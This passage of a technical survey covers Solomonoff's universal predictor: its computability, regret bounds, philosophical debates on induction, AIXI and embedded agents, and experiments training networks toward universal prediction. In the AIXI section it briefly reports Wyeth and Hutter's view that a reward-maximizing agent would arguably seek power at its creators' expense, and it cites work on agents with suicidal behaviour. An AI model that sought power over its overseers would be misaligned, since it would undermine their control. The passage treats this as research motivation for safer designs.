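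The drawback of normalizing M is that the result is computable only in a weaker sense. A program can approximate M from below, but not normalized M. The probabilities that normalized M assigns to all sequences of length n add up to exactly 1. If a program could approximate them from below, it could run until its estimates added up to 0.99, and every estimate would then be within 0.01 of the true value. The same method would work for any accuracy, so normalized M would be computable. But no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence, as normalized M does. The argument doesn't apply to M because its probabilities at length n add up to an unknown number below 1, so the program can't determine how close its estimates are to the true values.

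Normalized M is still limit-computable, which means a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value. The estimates may move up and down, and the program cannot determine how close they are. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves these results. The table compares M with two modified versions. The last version counts only the coin flips that lead to endless output, and its entries hold for at least some universal machines.

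| Version | Probability of a sequence | Next-symbol prediction |
|---|---|---|
| M | approximable from below | limit-computable |
| Normalized M | limit-computable | limit-computable |
| Endless output only | not limit-computable | not limit-computable |

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) lists the results in this form. A forecaster needs next-symbol predictions, and M's predictions are ratios of two quantities that a program can approximate only from below. An underestimate in the denominator makes the ratio too large, so even without normalization, M's predictions are only limit-computable. Normalization therefore makes these predictions no harder to compute by this classification.

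### Predicting from the shortest program alone

M(x) adds up the contributions of all programs whose output starts with x. A simpler alternative is to use only the largest contribution, 2^(−Km(x)), where Km(x), the monotone complexity of x, is the length of the shortest such program. Predicting the next symbol that gives the smallest Km is a universal form of minimum description length.

The two quantities are very close. Hutter (2005) collects what is known:

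- Km(x) is never smaller than −log₂ M(x), and it exceeds it by at most about 2 log₂ Km(x) bits.
- On typical sequences from any computable source, the difference stays below a constant, which depends on the sequence.
- Like M, 2^(−Km) dominates every computable distribution.

The shortest program alone gives whole sequences almost as much probability as all programs together, but its predictions for the next symbol can still be bad.

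As with ordinary compressors, the ratio of 2^(−Km) for two successive beginnings of a sequence is always a power of 1/2, such as 1, 1/2 or 1/4. If a coin shows 1 with probability 3/8, the prediction is therefore off by at least 1/8 at every step. Normalizing doesn't help in general. For binary sequences, it gives predictions such as 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, with nothing between 1/3 and 1/2. If a coin shows 1 with probability 5/12, midway between 1/3 and 1/2, the normalized prediction is always off by at least 1/12. It then loses on average at least 0.020 bits more per toss than a predictor that knows the coin's probability, while M's total extra loss on the same data stays below a constant.

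The predictions can also be bad when there is no randomness at all. Hutter constructs a universal machine that reads its first s bits as follows:

- s zeros make it print zeros forever.
- s ones make it behave like some ordinary universal machine from then on.
- Each of the other 2^s − 2 combinations stands for a different number t between 1 and 2^s − 2, and makes the machine print t−1 zeros and then ones.

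When s = 10 and the data are an endless run of zeros, the shortest program that continues with a 0 and the shortest one that continues with a 1 both have 10 bits at each of the first 1,022 positions. The normalized predictor therefore gives each symbol probability 1/2 at these positions and loses 1,022 bits. M gives the run a probability of at least 2^(−10), so its total loss never exceeds 10 bits. M does better because it counts all the 10-bit programs still consistent with the data, about 1,024 − t of them at position t, and only one of these predicts a 1. With s = 64, the number of bad predictions grows to about 1.8 · 10^19, even though the machine differs from an ordinary one only by a 64-bit prefix.

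This is the earlier problem of predicting with one model at a time, applied to universal prediction. It is also a case where naive normalization has linear regret. In Hutter's example, the ratios for 0 and 1 are both 1 after the first symbol, so their sum N is 2 and each step adds ln 2 to the loss.

The convergence proof for M fails for 2^(−Km) because it requires predictions that sum to at most 1, as well as dominance. When predictions meet this condition, every one-step divergence is at least zero, so a bound on the total also bounds each term. The ratios of 2^(−Km) can sum to more than 1, which can make a one-step term negative. For a coin that gives 1 with probability 3/8, ratios of 1/2 for a 1 and 1 for a 0 give a term of −0.40 nats. Negative terms can then cancel large errors at other steps and keep the total small. Normalization makes every term non-negative again, but the normalized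 predictor may no longer dominate the computable distributions.

Hutter shows that on a computable sequence, the ratios eventually converge to 1 for the correct symbol and to 0 for the others. The number of times the ratio for the correct symbol differs from 1 is at most the length in bits of the shortest program for the whole sequence. The ratios for the wrong symbols converge more slowly, as in the example with 1,022 positions. With random data, the predictions may never converge.

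Predicting with 2^(−K), where K is ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, works even worse. A program for K has to output the sequence and then halt, so it must also specify where the sequence ends. After n ones, a program can produce either extension, another one or a zero, from a description of n. The complexities of the two extensions therefore differ by at most a constant, and the ratio between their weights 2^(−K) stays bounded however large n is. The forecaster never becomes nearly certain that the next symbol is a one, even though K(x) differs from −log₂ M(x) by only a logarithmic number of bits.

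Hutter thinks that mild extra assumptions about the source may be enough to guarantee that predictions based on Km perform well, and he does not claim that these predictions fail on data that occur in practice.

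## Whether low regret justifies induction

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from past experience. The regularity of nature so far doesn't answer him, because relying on it is itself an inference from the past. Rathmanner and Hutter write that Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method can exist. Both sides accept the regret bounds for M but disagree about what the bounds justify.

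### Reliability and optimality

A predictor is reliable for a source if, with probability 1 under that source, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. M is reliable for every computable source. This guarantee applies only if a computable source generates the data, and Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, isn't subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians are. Replying that all physical processes are computable adds another assumption about nature, one that is hard to evaluate.

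A predictor is optimal relative to a set of predictors if its regret against each of them stays below a constant on every sequence. A mixture is optimal in this sense relative to its components, since its regret against a component with weight w is at most ln(1/w). The proof requires no assumption about the source of the data, so the bound holds whether the data come from a computer, a quantum process or a malicious opponent.

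A predictor can have low regret and still have high loss. If the data are fair coin flips, no rival is likely to achieve a loss much below ln 2 per symbol, and the mixture's loss is about the same.

The mixture can also fail to converge when one of its component predictors does. Consider an equal mixture of two predictors on an endless run of zeros. The first is Laplace's rule, which assigns another 0 the probability t/(t+1) at position t, so its probability approaches 1. The second assigns another 0 probability 1 except at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it assigns each symbol probability 1/2. Just before each of these positions, both predictors have assigned the same probability to the zeros so far, so the mixture weights them equally and assigns the next 0 a probability of about 3/4. This happens at every power of two, although the mixture's regret against Laplace's rule never exceeds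 ln 2. Constant regret allows infinitely many such errors, but only if they become increasingly rare.

### Reichenbach and Schurz

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach conceded that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method can. His straight rule estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its observed frequency. These estimates converge to the long-run frequency if one exists, and no method could find one otherwise.

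Sterkenburg describes this vindication as ultimately unconvincing. The argument doesn't single out the straight rule, because any rule that adds a vanishing correction to the observed frequency converges to the same limit. The long-run frequency can also be useless for prediction. On the sequence 0101…, it is 1/2, and a forecaster who predicts with it loses ln 2 at every step, while one who predicts the alternation with certainty loses nothing. Regret optimality avoids this second problem because it compares the forecasts themselves, and it holds at every sequence length, not only in the limit.

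Gerhard Schurz applies induction to prediction methods instead of events. His meta-inductivist gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far, an approach he justifies with regret bounds from machine learning. With N methods and log loss, an equal mixture guarantees regret of at most ln N. The methods may include fortune-telling, and if a fortune-teller predicts better than the scientists, the mixture will come to follow her. Schurz adds that scientific induction has in fact had the best record, so the meta-inductivist has reason to favour it. This second step appeals to past success, but it isn't circular in Hume's sense, because the reason for following successful methods is a theorem that requires no assumptions about nature. The argument supports relying on induction for now, and would favour switching if another method overtook it.

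A finite pool leaves out methods that nobody has proposed yet. One remedy is to include every computable predictor. By the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any explicit procedure, this pool contains every method that anyone could follow. A mixture over the pool has constant regret against each of them, but the mixture isn't computable, so nobody could follow it.

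### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no cleverer construction can avoid this. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to use formal rules to define how strongly evidence supports a prediction. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument as a conflict between two conditions for an adequate method: it should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should be computable.

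Let p be any computable predictor of binary sequences. Build a sequence one bit at a time by running p on the bits so far and writing down whichever bit p considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. Each bit has a probability of at most 1/2 under p, so p loses at least n ln 2 on the first n bits. But the sequence is computable, since a program only needs to run p and do the opposite. Some computable rival therefore predicts the whole sequence with certainty and loses nothing, and p's regret against it is at least n ln 2. (If a program can only approximate p's probabilities, it may be unable to recognize an exact tie. Using ever more accurate approximations solves this and lowers the bound by at most 1 nat in total.)

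Laplace's rule initially gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so the sequence starts with 0. The rule then gives another 0 probability 2/3, so the next bit is 1. That produces another tie, and the pattern repeats as 010101…. After 100 bits, the total loss of Laplace's rule is 71.4 nats, slightly more than 100 ln 2 = 69.3, while a predictor that assigns probability 1 to this alternating sequence has zero loss.

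The rival can simply run p on the data at each step and bet everything on the opposite of p's prediction, which takes hardly longer than running p. It would predict very badly on almost any other sequence, but a guarantee against all computable rivals has to cover it too. Since the uniform predictor's regret never exceeds n ln 2, no computable predictor has a better worst case against all computable rivals.

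### One predictor for each estimator

The horizon mixture is compatible with this result because the forecaster builds it after seeing the offline estimator, whereas in Putnam's argument the predictor comes first and an opponent then picks the rival. The mixture is computable whenever the estimator is, and its extra regret is at most 2 ln(n+2), so for every computable estimator there is a computable predictor that stays close to it.

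Suppose a forecaster builds the horizon mixture for NML on coins, and an opponent constructs the mixture's diagonal sequence. An estimator that assigns this sequence probability 1 is computable and already time-consistent, so using it online adds no regret. The mixture's regret against this estimator is at least n ln 2, which is consistent with the mixture's logarithmic bound because that bound covers only regret against NML.

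Putnam thought that the hypothetico-deductive method could meet both conditions. In this method, scientists propose hypotheses one after another and always use the earliest one that fits all the data. If anyone ever proposes the true pattern, the method eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, replies that this depends on where the hypotheses come from. If a program supplies them, the whole method is computable and fails by the diagonal argument. Every computable pattern appears on some list that a program can produce, but no such list contains them all. If the supply isn't computable, Carnap could use the same hypotheses, since a Bayesian mixture over them would also find the true one.

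Such a list can still be very large. A program can go through all possible predictors and replace any forecast that takes more than t³ steps at position t with 1/2. The mixture over this list is computable, and on every sequence it has constant regret against every predictor that keeps to the time limit. The diagonal argument shows that the mixture must take longer than the limit. A forecaster can therefore be vindicated in Reichenbach's sense against any pool of rivals that a program can list, provided the forecaster may use more computing time than they do.

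### Can M be one of its own rivals?

Solomonoff and Levin enlarge the pool to all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. M belongs to this pool and has constant regret against every member. Putnam's construction no longer works directly, because a program can't determine M's forecast in order to do the opposite. Sterkenburg writes that M would be vindicated in Reichenbach's sense if this pool contained every possible learning method.

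His objection is that a forecaster has to issue next-symbol predictions, and M's predictions are harder to compute than M itself. Suppose a program could approximate them from below. It could then search longer and longer runs of ones, improving its estimates as it went, until it found a run after which M gave another 1 a probability above 1/2. Such a run exists because M's probability for another 1 approaches 1 as the run grows. The program could write that run followed by a 0, add ones until M again gave the next 1 more than 1/2, write another 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would give the correct symbol a probability below 1/2 infinitely often. This contradicts M's convergence on computable sequences, so no such program exists.

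M's predictions are limit-computable, and so are the opposite predictions. If the pool is enlarged again, to all limit-computable predictors, it therefore includes both M and a predictor that forecasts the opposite of M, against which M has linear regret. Sterkenburg notes that the same thing happens at every level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable functions.

The objection is to the claim that M is an available method, and it doesn't weaken M's regret bound. Anyone who tried to use M would have to decide at each step when to stop improving the estimate and issue a forecast. If a program makes these decisions, the result is a computable predictor, and some other computable predictor beats it by at least ln 2 per symbol. If no program can make them, the forecaster isn't following a method that anyone could write down.

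M's probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1, which raises a further problem of interpretation. If M gives 0.45 to each of two possible next symbols, a forecaster who treats these probabilities as fair prices would sell a bet on each for 0.45. One bet must pay out 1, so the forecaster is certain to lose 0.10. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes two ways to avoid this loss. One is to normalize M, and the other is to interpret the missing 0.10 as the probability that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg finds the second interpretation odd, because sequence prediction is supposed to be general enough to encode anything in the data, including an ending. He also asks why anyone who has given up computability would still want semimeasures, when a mixture over all computable distributions is a proper predictor and also has constant regret against each of them.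 Under log loss, the missing probability is harmless because normalizing M never increases its loss.

### M as a gold standard

Rathmanner and Hutter call incomputability the major remaining issue and treat M as a standard for practical methods to approach. They suggest that any useful computable approach to induction approximates M in some way. Sterkenburg replies that useless approaches do too. For any computable predictor, someone can design a universal machine and a time limit that make the predictor count as an approximation of M.

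Neth argues that two common defences of M conflict. When critics object that M depends on the choice of universal machine, defenders answer that all versions of M converge as data accumulate. When critics object that M is uncomputable, defenders point to computable approximations, but these need not converge with one another.

For example, one forecaster uses the uniform predictor, and another gives weight 1/2 to an endless run of zeros and 1/2 to the uniform predictor. If the data are all zeros, the first forecaster keeps giving the next zero probability 1/2, while the second becomes nearly certain of it. Before seeing any data, the second forecaster gives this permanent disagreement probability 1/2. Neth considers requiring all approximations to give probability zero to the same events, which would restore convergence. Every approximation would then rule out the same computable sequences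 in advance, whereas M was supposed to learn all of them.

The gold standard gives some guidance. With more computing time, a mixture can include more predictors, and each addition extends the regret guarantee. Sterkenburg considers the resulting advice, to include as many hypotheses as possible, too obvious to need the theory. But the theory also shows how little the extra hypotheses can reduce accuracy. Going from a thousand equally weighted predictors to a million raises the regret bound by only 6.9 nats, so the main obstacle is computing time. The theory doesn't determine which predictors a forecaster should include first.

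### The choice of machine

The constant factor between two versions of M depends on their universal machines. Sterkenburg points out that for a fixed sequence, the factor can be anything, because one can choose the machines after the sequence.

Suppose a machine reads its first 20 bits and, for every combination except one, prints ten zeros and then ones forever. After the remaining combination, it behaves like some ordinary universal machine, so it is universal too. But after ten zeros, its version of M assigns a probability of more than 0.999999 to the next bit being 1.

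Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has observed it yet. All observed emeralds are both green and grue, but the first description predicts that the next one will be green and the second that it will be blue. Calling "green" simpler doesn't settle which prediction to prefer, because simplicity depends on which words are basic in a language. Similarly, "ten zeros, then ones" is basic in the machine above.

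If the eleventh symbol is another 0, every program that predicted ones drops out, and the two versions of M make the same predictions from then on. The gruesome version has lost 20 bits more than the ordinary one, and that gap never grows. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 work on learning agents, notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds asymptotically even with terrible universal machines. But a prefix of 1,000 bits would raise the gap to 1,000 bits, and prefixes can be arbitrarily long. This objection does affect the regret bound itself, because the bound contains a constant that nobody can limit without first choosing a machine. For a short data set, that constant can exceed the loss from uniform guessing.

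Rathmanner and Hutter accept that probabilities can reasonably differ between people. In their example, Fred has drawn 50 white and 20 black balls from an urn and Scott has drawn 30 white and 40 black, so they rightly expect different proportions in future. Fred and Scott disagree because they have seen different data, whereas two forecasters with different universal machines can disagree just as strongly after seeing the same data.

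### Occam's razor

If every binary sequence of length n is equally likely, every predictor has an average log loss of at least n ln 2, and only the uniform predictor achieves this minimum. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible data. Rathmanner and Hutter find the assumption of equal likelihood absurd. Someone who has seen only black ravens doesn't think the next one is as likely to be white as black. They argue that the world is full of structure, and that M exploits it without any assumption about which kind, by favouring simple explanations in line with Occam's razor.

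This reason to expect M's loss to be low relies on a claim about nature. Critics have called a similar assumption in machine learning circular, since the evidence that such assumptions work is that they have worked so far. The regret bound doesn't need the claim about nature, because it also holds on patternless sequences, where M does about as badly as every computable predictor.

Other writers have used M to justify Occam's razor. They argue that M gives more probability to sequences with short programs, and M is reliable, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) rejects this argument. M is a mixture, and any mixture is reliable if the true source is one of its components. M's reliability therefore follows from the assumption that the source belongs to the class it covers, and simplicity plays no part in the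 proof.

M is also less closely tied to short programs than it appears, because the random input that defines it doesn't have to come from a fair coin. If the coin shows 1 with probability 0.9, a program of ten ones has probability of about 0.35, while the one-bit program 0 has probability 0.1, so the longer program gets more weight.

M's regret bound grows with K(μ), so it is smaller for simpler sources, but a forecaster can have nearly the same guarantee against a simple source without favouring short programs. Suppose a program lists all the semimeasures in the pool in an arbitrary order, and the forecaster gives the i-th one weight 1/(i(i+1)). The usual version of M, which does favour short programs, is somewhere on this list. If it is number one million, its weight is about 10^(−12), so the forecaster's total loss is never more than about 40 bits above M's.

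## From prediction regret to the performance of agents

Someone who hears a weather forecast still has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and log loss doesn't measure how bad it is to get wet. Low log regret leads to good decisions as long as the decisions don't affect the data. When they do, an agent can predict almost perfectly and still get far less reward than it could have.

### Decisions that don't affect the data

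Suppose that at each step a decision-maker picks an action, sees the next symbol, and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on both. Taking an umbrella doesn't change tomorrow's weather, so the best plan is to minimize the expected loss one step at a time. An informed decision-maker does this with the true probabilities and has an expected total loss of L. Another decision-maker uses the predictions of normalized M instead. Let H be the expected log regret of these predictions against the true source μ, which is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. Hutter gives the bound

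extra loss ≤ H + √(4LH + H²)

If K(μ) and the constant add up to 100 bits, H is at most 69.3 nats. If the informed decision-maker loses 1,000 over 10,000 days, the other loses at most 600 more. If the informed decision-maker loses 100,000 over a million days, the other loses at most 5,335 more. The bound on the extra loss falls from 60% to about 5% of the informed decision-maker's loss.

The square root is easiest to understand when the action is a guess at the next symbol and each wrong guess has a loss of 1. Suppose the most probable symbol is more probable than another by x. Guessing the other one raises the chance of an error by x. A predictor makes this mistake only if it gives the second symbol at least as much probability as the first, and then its expected log loss at that step is at least x²/2 nats above the minimum. If its excess log loss over n steps can total H nats, it can make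 the mistake at every step when x = √(2H/n), which adds √(2Hn) errors. On such data the informed decision-maker is wrong about half the time, so L is about n/2 and the main term of the bound, √(4LH), is also about √(2Hn). If L is small, one symbol is usually much more probable than the rest, and a predictor has to be badly wrong before its guess changes. When L is 0, the bound is only 2H.

The proof for wrong guesses depends on M only through its expected log regret, so it also covers predictors built from offline estimators. If the data come from q_n, H for the horizon mixture is at most 2 ln(n+2), or 18.4 nats at n = 10,000. With L = 1,000, the mixture makes at most 291 more errors than someone who knows q_n.

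Hutter also applies the general bound to gambling. If a bettor wins or loses 1 unit on each bet, and an informed bettor would gain 0.1 units per bet on average, then a bettor with H = 69.3 needs at most about 111,000 bets to be in profit on average.

If losses range from 0 to some larger number, and L grows in proportion to that number, then the bound on the extra loss does too. The bound therefore guarantees little to someone whom a single bad forecast could ruin.

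### When actions change the data

An agent acts, receives a percept (an observation and usually a reward), and acts again. An environment gives the probability of each percept given the actions and percepts so far. A mixture over environments has the usual log regret of at most ln(1/w) on the percepts, whatever the actions, where w is the weight of the true environment μ. The agent incurs log loss only on the percepts it receives, so its forecasts for actions it does not take may be wrong forever without adding to its regret. The offline estimates in Foster and colleagues' work have a similar weakness on new inputs.

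In the same paper, from 2001, Hutter wrote that loss bounds for agents that influence their environment had yet to be proven. A simple example shows that the bound for passive decisions can't hold for such agents. An agent has 1,000 steps and stands before a door. It earns a reward of 0.5 for each step it waits. If it goes through, it can never come back, and it earns 1 per step from then on if there is a garden behind the door and 0 if there is a pit. The agent assigns some weight to the garden and the rest to the pit, and maximizes its expected reward.

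| True environment | Weight on the garden | Action | Total log regret | Reward | Best possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit | 0.9 | goes through at once | ln 10 = 2.3 | 0 | 500 |
| Garden | 0.1 | waits throughout | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the pit, the agent learns the truth from a single percept and predicts every later reward correctly, but no action can get it out. With loss defined as 1 minus the reward, a log regret of 2.3 nats would have limited the extra loss to about 70 if the agent's actions hadn't mattered, but the actual extra loss is 500.

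The waiting agent never makes a wrong forecast. Both environments give the same reward for waiting, so the data never change the weights the agent assigns to them. It could find out what is behind the door only by going through, and a rule that forced it to explore would send it into the pit in the environment where the door leads there.

Better weights can't solve the problem for both environments at once. An agent that waits k steps and then goes through has a reward regret of 500 − k/2 if there is a pit and k/2 if there is a garden. These always add up to 500, so every policy, including a randomized one, has a regret of at least 250 in one of the two environments. An equal mixture, by contrast, has a log regret of at most ln 2 in both. Guarantees for reward therefore need some further assumption, for example that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

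### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that plans with a universal mixture. The mixture includes every environment that a program can approximate from below, including semimeasures, and gives environment ν weight 2^(−K(ν)). AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under this mixture, where later rewards usually count for less. It has no separate rule for exploration. It tries an unfamiliar action when that action has the highest expected total reward, including the expected benefit of what it would learn.

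If the true environment is computable, AIXI's log regret on its own history is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. But the door example still applies, and its outcome depends on the choice of universal machine. A machine like the gruesome one described earlier can put nearly all the weight on a pit behind the door. In passive prediction, the next symbol corrects this after a loss of 20 bits. An agent that never opens the door doesn't receive that symbol, so a constant that is harmless for M in the long run can permanently determine what AIXI does.

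In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions, which assign a value to each whole history. They do this partly for safety. They think a reward-maximizing agent would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose, so they want agents whose goals a designer can specify directly.

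Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent can choose the time t at which it collects a single reward of 1 − 1/t. It gets nothing if it never collects, but it would always get more by waiting one more step. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which means that events in the distant future can change it only slightly.

### What missing probability is worth

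AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, so it can leave some probability unassigned. This is harmless under log loss, but an agent has to assign a utility to the missing probability, and that choice can change its actions.

The missing probability can be interpreted as the probability that the interaction ends, an event the literature calls death. The agent then keeps the rewards it has collected and gets nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting it as ignorance about what comes next. Under this interpretation, the agent considers every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. They evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility over this set, which for these semimeasures equals the Choquet integral.

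Their example is a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is taken, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward is given. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so always taking action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1.

The probability of receiving the t-th payment from action 2 is 2^(−t). If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, and the agent should play safe. If it means ignorance, the worst outcome is a reward of 1 at every later step, the lowest this environment allows. Wyeth and Hutter note that the risky policy is worth more on this reading, and its value works out to 4/3.

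| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, with 0 also a possible reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Normalization | 1 | 2 |

The supposedly pessimistic agent in the second row takes the risk because its list of possible rewards contains nothing below 1. Adding 0 to the list makes the agent avoid the risk, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always agree when rewards are never negative and 0 is among them. Normalization removes the danger from the agent's calculations.

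The death reading is also odd, because subtracting the same number from every reward can change which policy the agent prefers. For an agent that can't die, it makes no difference. If we subtract 3 from both rewards here, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one is worth −1/3. The agent now prefers the action that may kill it, because death gives a reward of 0 and every other outcome gives less. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter that describes such suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

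The ignorance reading has a technical advantage, though it is a weak reason to prefer that reading. Under it, if a program can approximate the utility function and the mixture from below, it can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This is not true in general under the death reading with negative rewards. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have settled which reading is better. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an actual chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

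### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI treats its own policy as outside the world. It predicts percepts given its actions, but it doesn't predict the actions. This is a problem when other agents in the environment try to predict AIXI, because AIXI would have to model their beliefs about it to model them well.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) replaces environments with "universes", which give joint probabilities for the agent's percepts and its own actions. A Bayesian agent with a mixture over universes therefore learns about itself in the same way as it learns about everything else, and log loss covers its actions too. If the mixture contains the true universe, a condition known as a grain of truth, the agent's predictions of its percepts and actions converge to the true probabilities along its history.

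The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, so the agent's class of hypotheses has to include universes that contain agents like itself. AIXI's own class doesn't, for the same kind of reason that no computable predictor can cover all computable predictors. Meulemans and colleagues construct a class that includes all computable universes and satisfies the condition. They use reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets programs query it about other programs that use the same oracle.

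Predicting oneself also changes what counts as a good choice, because an agent's own action becomes evidence about similar agents. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent treats its twin's choice as fixed, defecting is better whatever the twin does. If it instead gives probability p to the twin choosing as it does, its expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) for defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7. Philosophers call the first way of reasoning causal decision theory and the second evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents reason in the second way, argue that a universal prior favours this reasoning, since a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description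 than one with two unrelated agents.

They prove that such agents, given a grain of truth, converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions that no agent takes. The agent that waits at the door because it wrongly expects a pit is a single-agent example. Self-prediction may make the problem harder to notice, since an agent that is nearly certain it will wait has almost no data on what happens when it doesn't.

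### Batch regret

Meulemans and colleagues point out that current AI agents built on large pretrained models are also joint predictors of actions and percepts. Their pretraining minimizes log loss, so regret is a natural measure of how well it worked. But ordinary regret is defined for a predictor that starts without data, whereas a pretrained model has already trained on a lot of it.

The batch regret of Bondaschi and Gastpar accounts for this. A source generates m training sequences and one test sequence, all independent and of length n. The predictor receives the training sequences and then predicts the test sequence symbol by symbol. Its batch regret is its expected log loss on the test sequence minus that of the true source. When m = 0, batch regret is ordinary expected regret.

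For coins that aren't too close to always showing the same side, a smoothed counting rule has a batch regret of about

(1/2) ln(1 + 1/m)

which doesn't depend on n. After t tosses, uncertainty about the bias adds about 1/(2t) nats to the expected loss on the next one. The test tosses come after mn training tosses, and summing 1/(2t) from t = mn to t = mn + n gives the formula. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones, in nats, for n = 1,000.

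| The predictor counts symbols in | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the test sequence only | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| the training sequences only | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| both | 0.35 | 0.048 | 0.0050 |

Training on one sequence removes most of the regret. Continuing to learn during the test helps noticeably after one training sequence but hardly at all after a hundred.

Coins that almost always show the same side are harder. If the rule adds β to each count, its batch regret on a coin that never shows one side is about β ln(1 + 1/m), which grows with β. If β is too small, the regret is highest on coins that show their rare side only a few times in the training data. Bondaschi and Gastpar find that for large m the best compromise is β ≈ 0.509, almost the same as the 1/2 in the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule.

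### Training networks towards universal prediction

Batch regret assumes that the training and test data come from one source. Large models are trained on data from many sources and have to infer the source of each sequence from its beginning. Suppose each training sequence is drawn from source ν with probability w_ν. The predictor with the lowest average log loss is then the mixture of the sources with weights w_ν. Training therefore pushes a network towards Bayesian prediction without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it.

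In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used this to train networks towards Solomonoff's predictor. They generated random programs, ran each for up to 1,000 steps on a small universal machine, and trained networks on the output. They also used two simpler kinds of data, variable-order Markov sources and a set of 15 algorithmic tasks such as reversing strings. Each network trained on 64 million sequences of at most 256 symbols. They evaluated the networks by expected regret against the true source on 6,000 new sequences.

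The Markov sources gave the clearest result because their optimal predictor is known to be context tree weighting, an efficient mixture over all such sources up to a given depth. The largest transformer (the architecture behind most language models) matched this predictor's regret, and the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, came close. Smaller networks had higher regret.

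Nobody can compute the optimal predictor for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on its log loss instead. They based the bound on the length of the program that generated each sequence, after removing redundant instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, but the bound is loose, so the result doesn't show how close they came to the optimal predictor. Training on random programs also transferred somewhat to the other two kinds of data, though the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small.

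On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. As with the horizon mixture's component q̄_256, the training loss does not constrain predictions beyond length 256, so the network's architecture determines them.

These experiments used small networks by today's standards, and researchers have since mostly studied other questions. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 165 GB of text, images and audio and measured how well they compressed new files. The models could handle several types of data, but they generally did badly on types missing from their training. Compressed size is log loss, but it can't be converted into regret against the source here because nobody knows the true source of a photograph or a novel.

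In a 2026 review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that ordinary next-symbol training on diverse data teaches networks to compress in the way Solomonoff's theory describes. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a low log loss doesn't show that a network weights programs by 2^(−length). The objection is correct, but it matters only for sources unlike the training data, because low regret on familiar sources is valuable however the network achieves it. M's guarantee covers every computable source, and no experiment on a sample of sources can establish such a guarantee for a network.

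### Small average error, large error in rare cases

A real network only approximates the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study how much of the mixture's guarantee still holds for the network. If the network's average log loss in training is within η bits of the mixture's, then its total squared prediction error, averaged over sources with the training weights, exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2. For a single source with weight w, however, the excess can be of order η/w.

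The construction uses a source that always produces the same sequence, and a beginning of that sequence that has probability one in a million under the mixture. The network copies the mixture everywhere except after this beginning, where it treats the next 10,000 bits as fair coin flips. Each of these predictions adds at most 1 bit to the log loss, but only one training sequence in a million starts this way, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. On the source's sequence, each of the 10,000 predictions has a squared error of 1/2, for a total of 5,000. If the source's weight is also about one in a million, the mixture's total squared error on that sequence is at most about 14.

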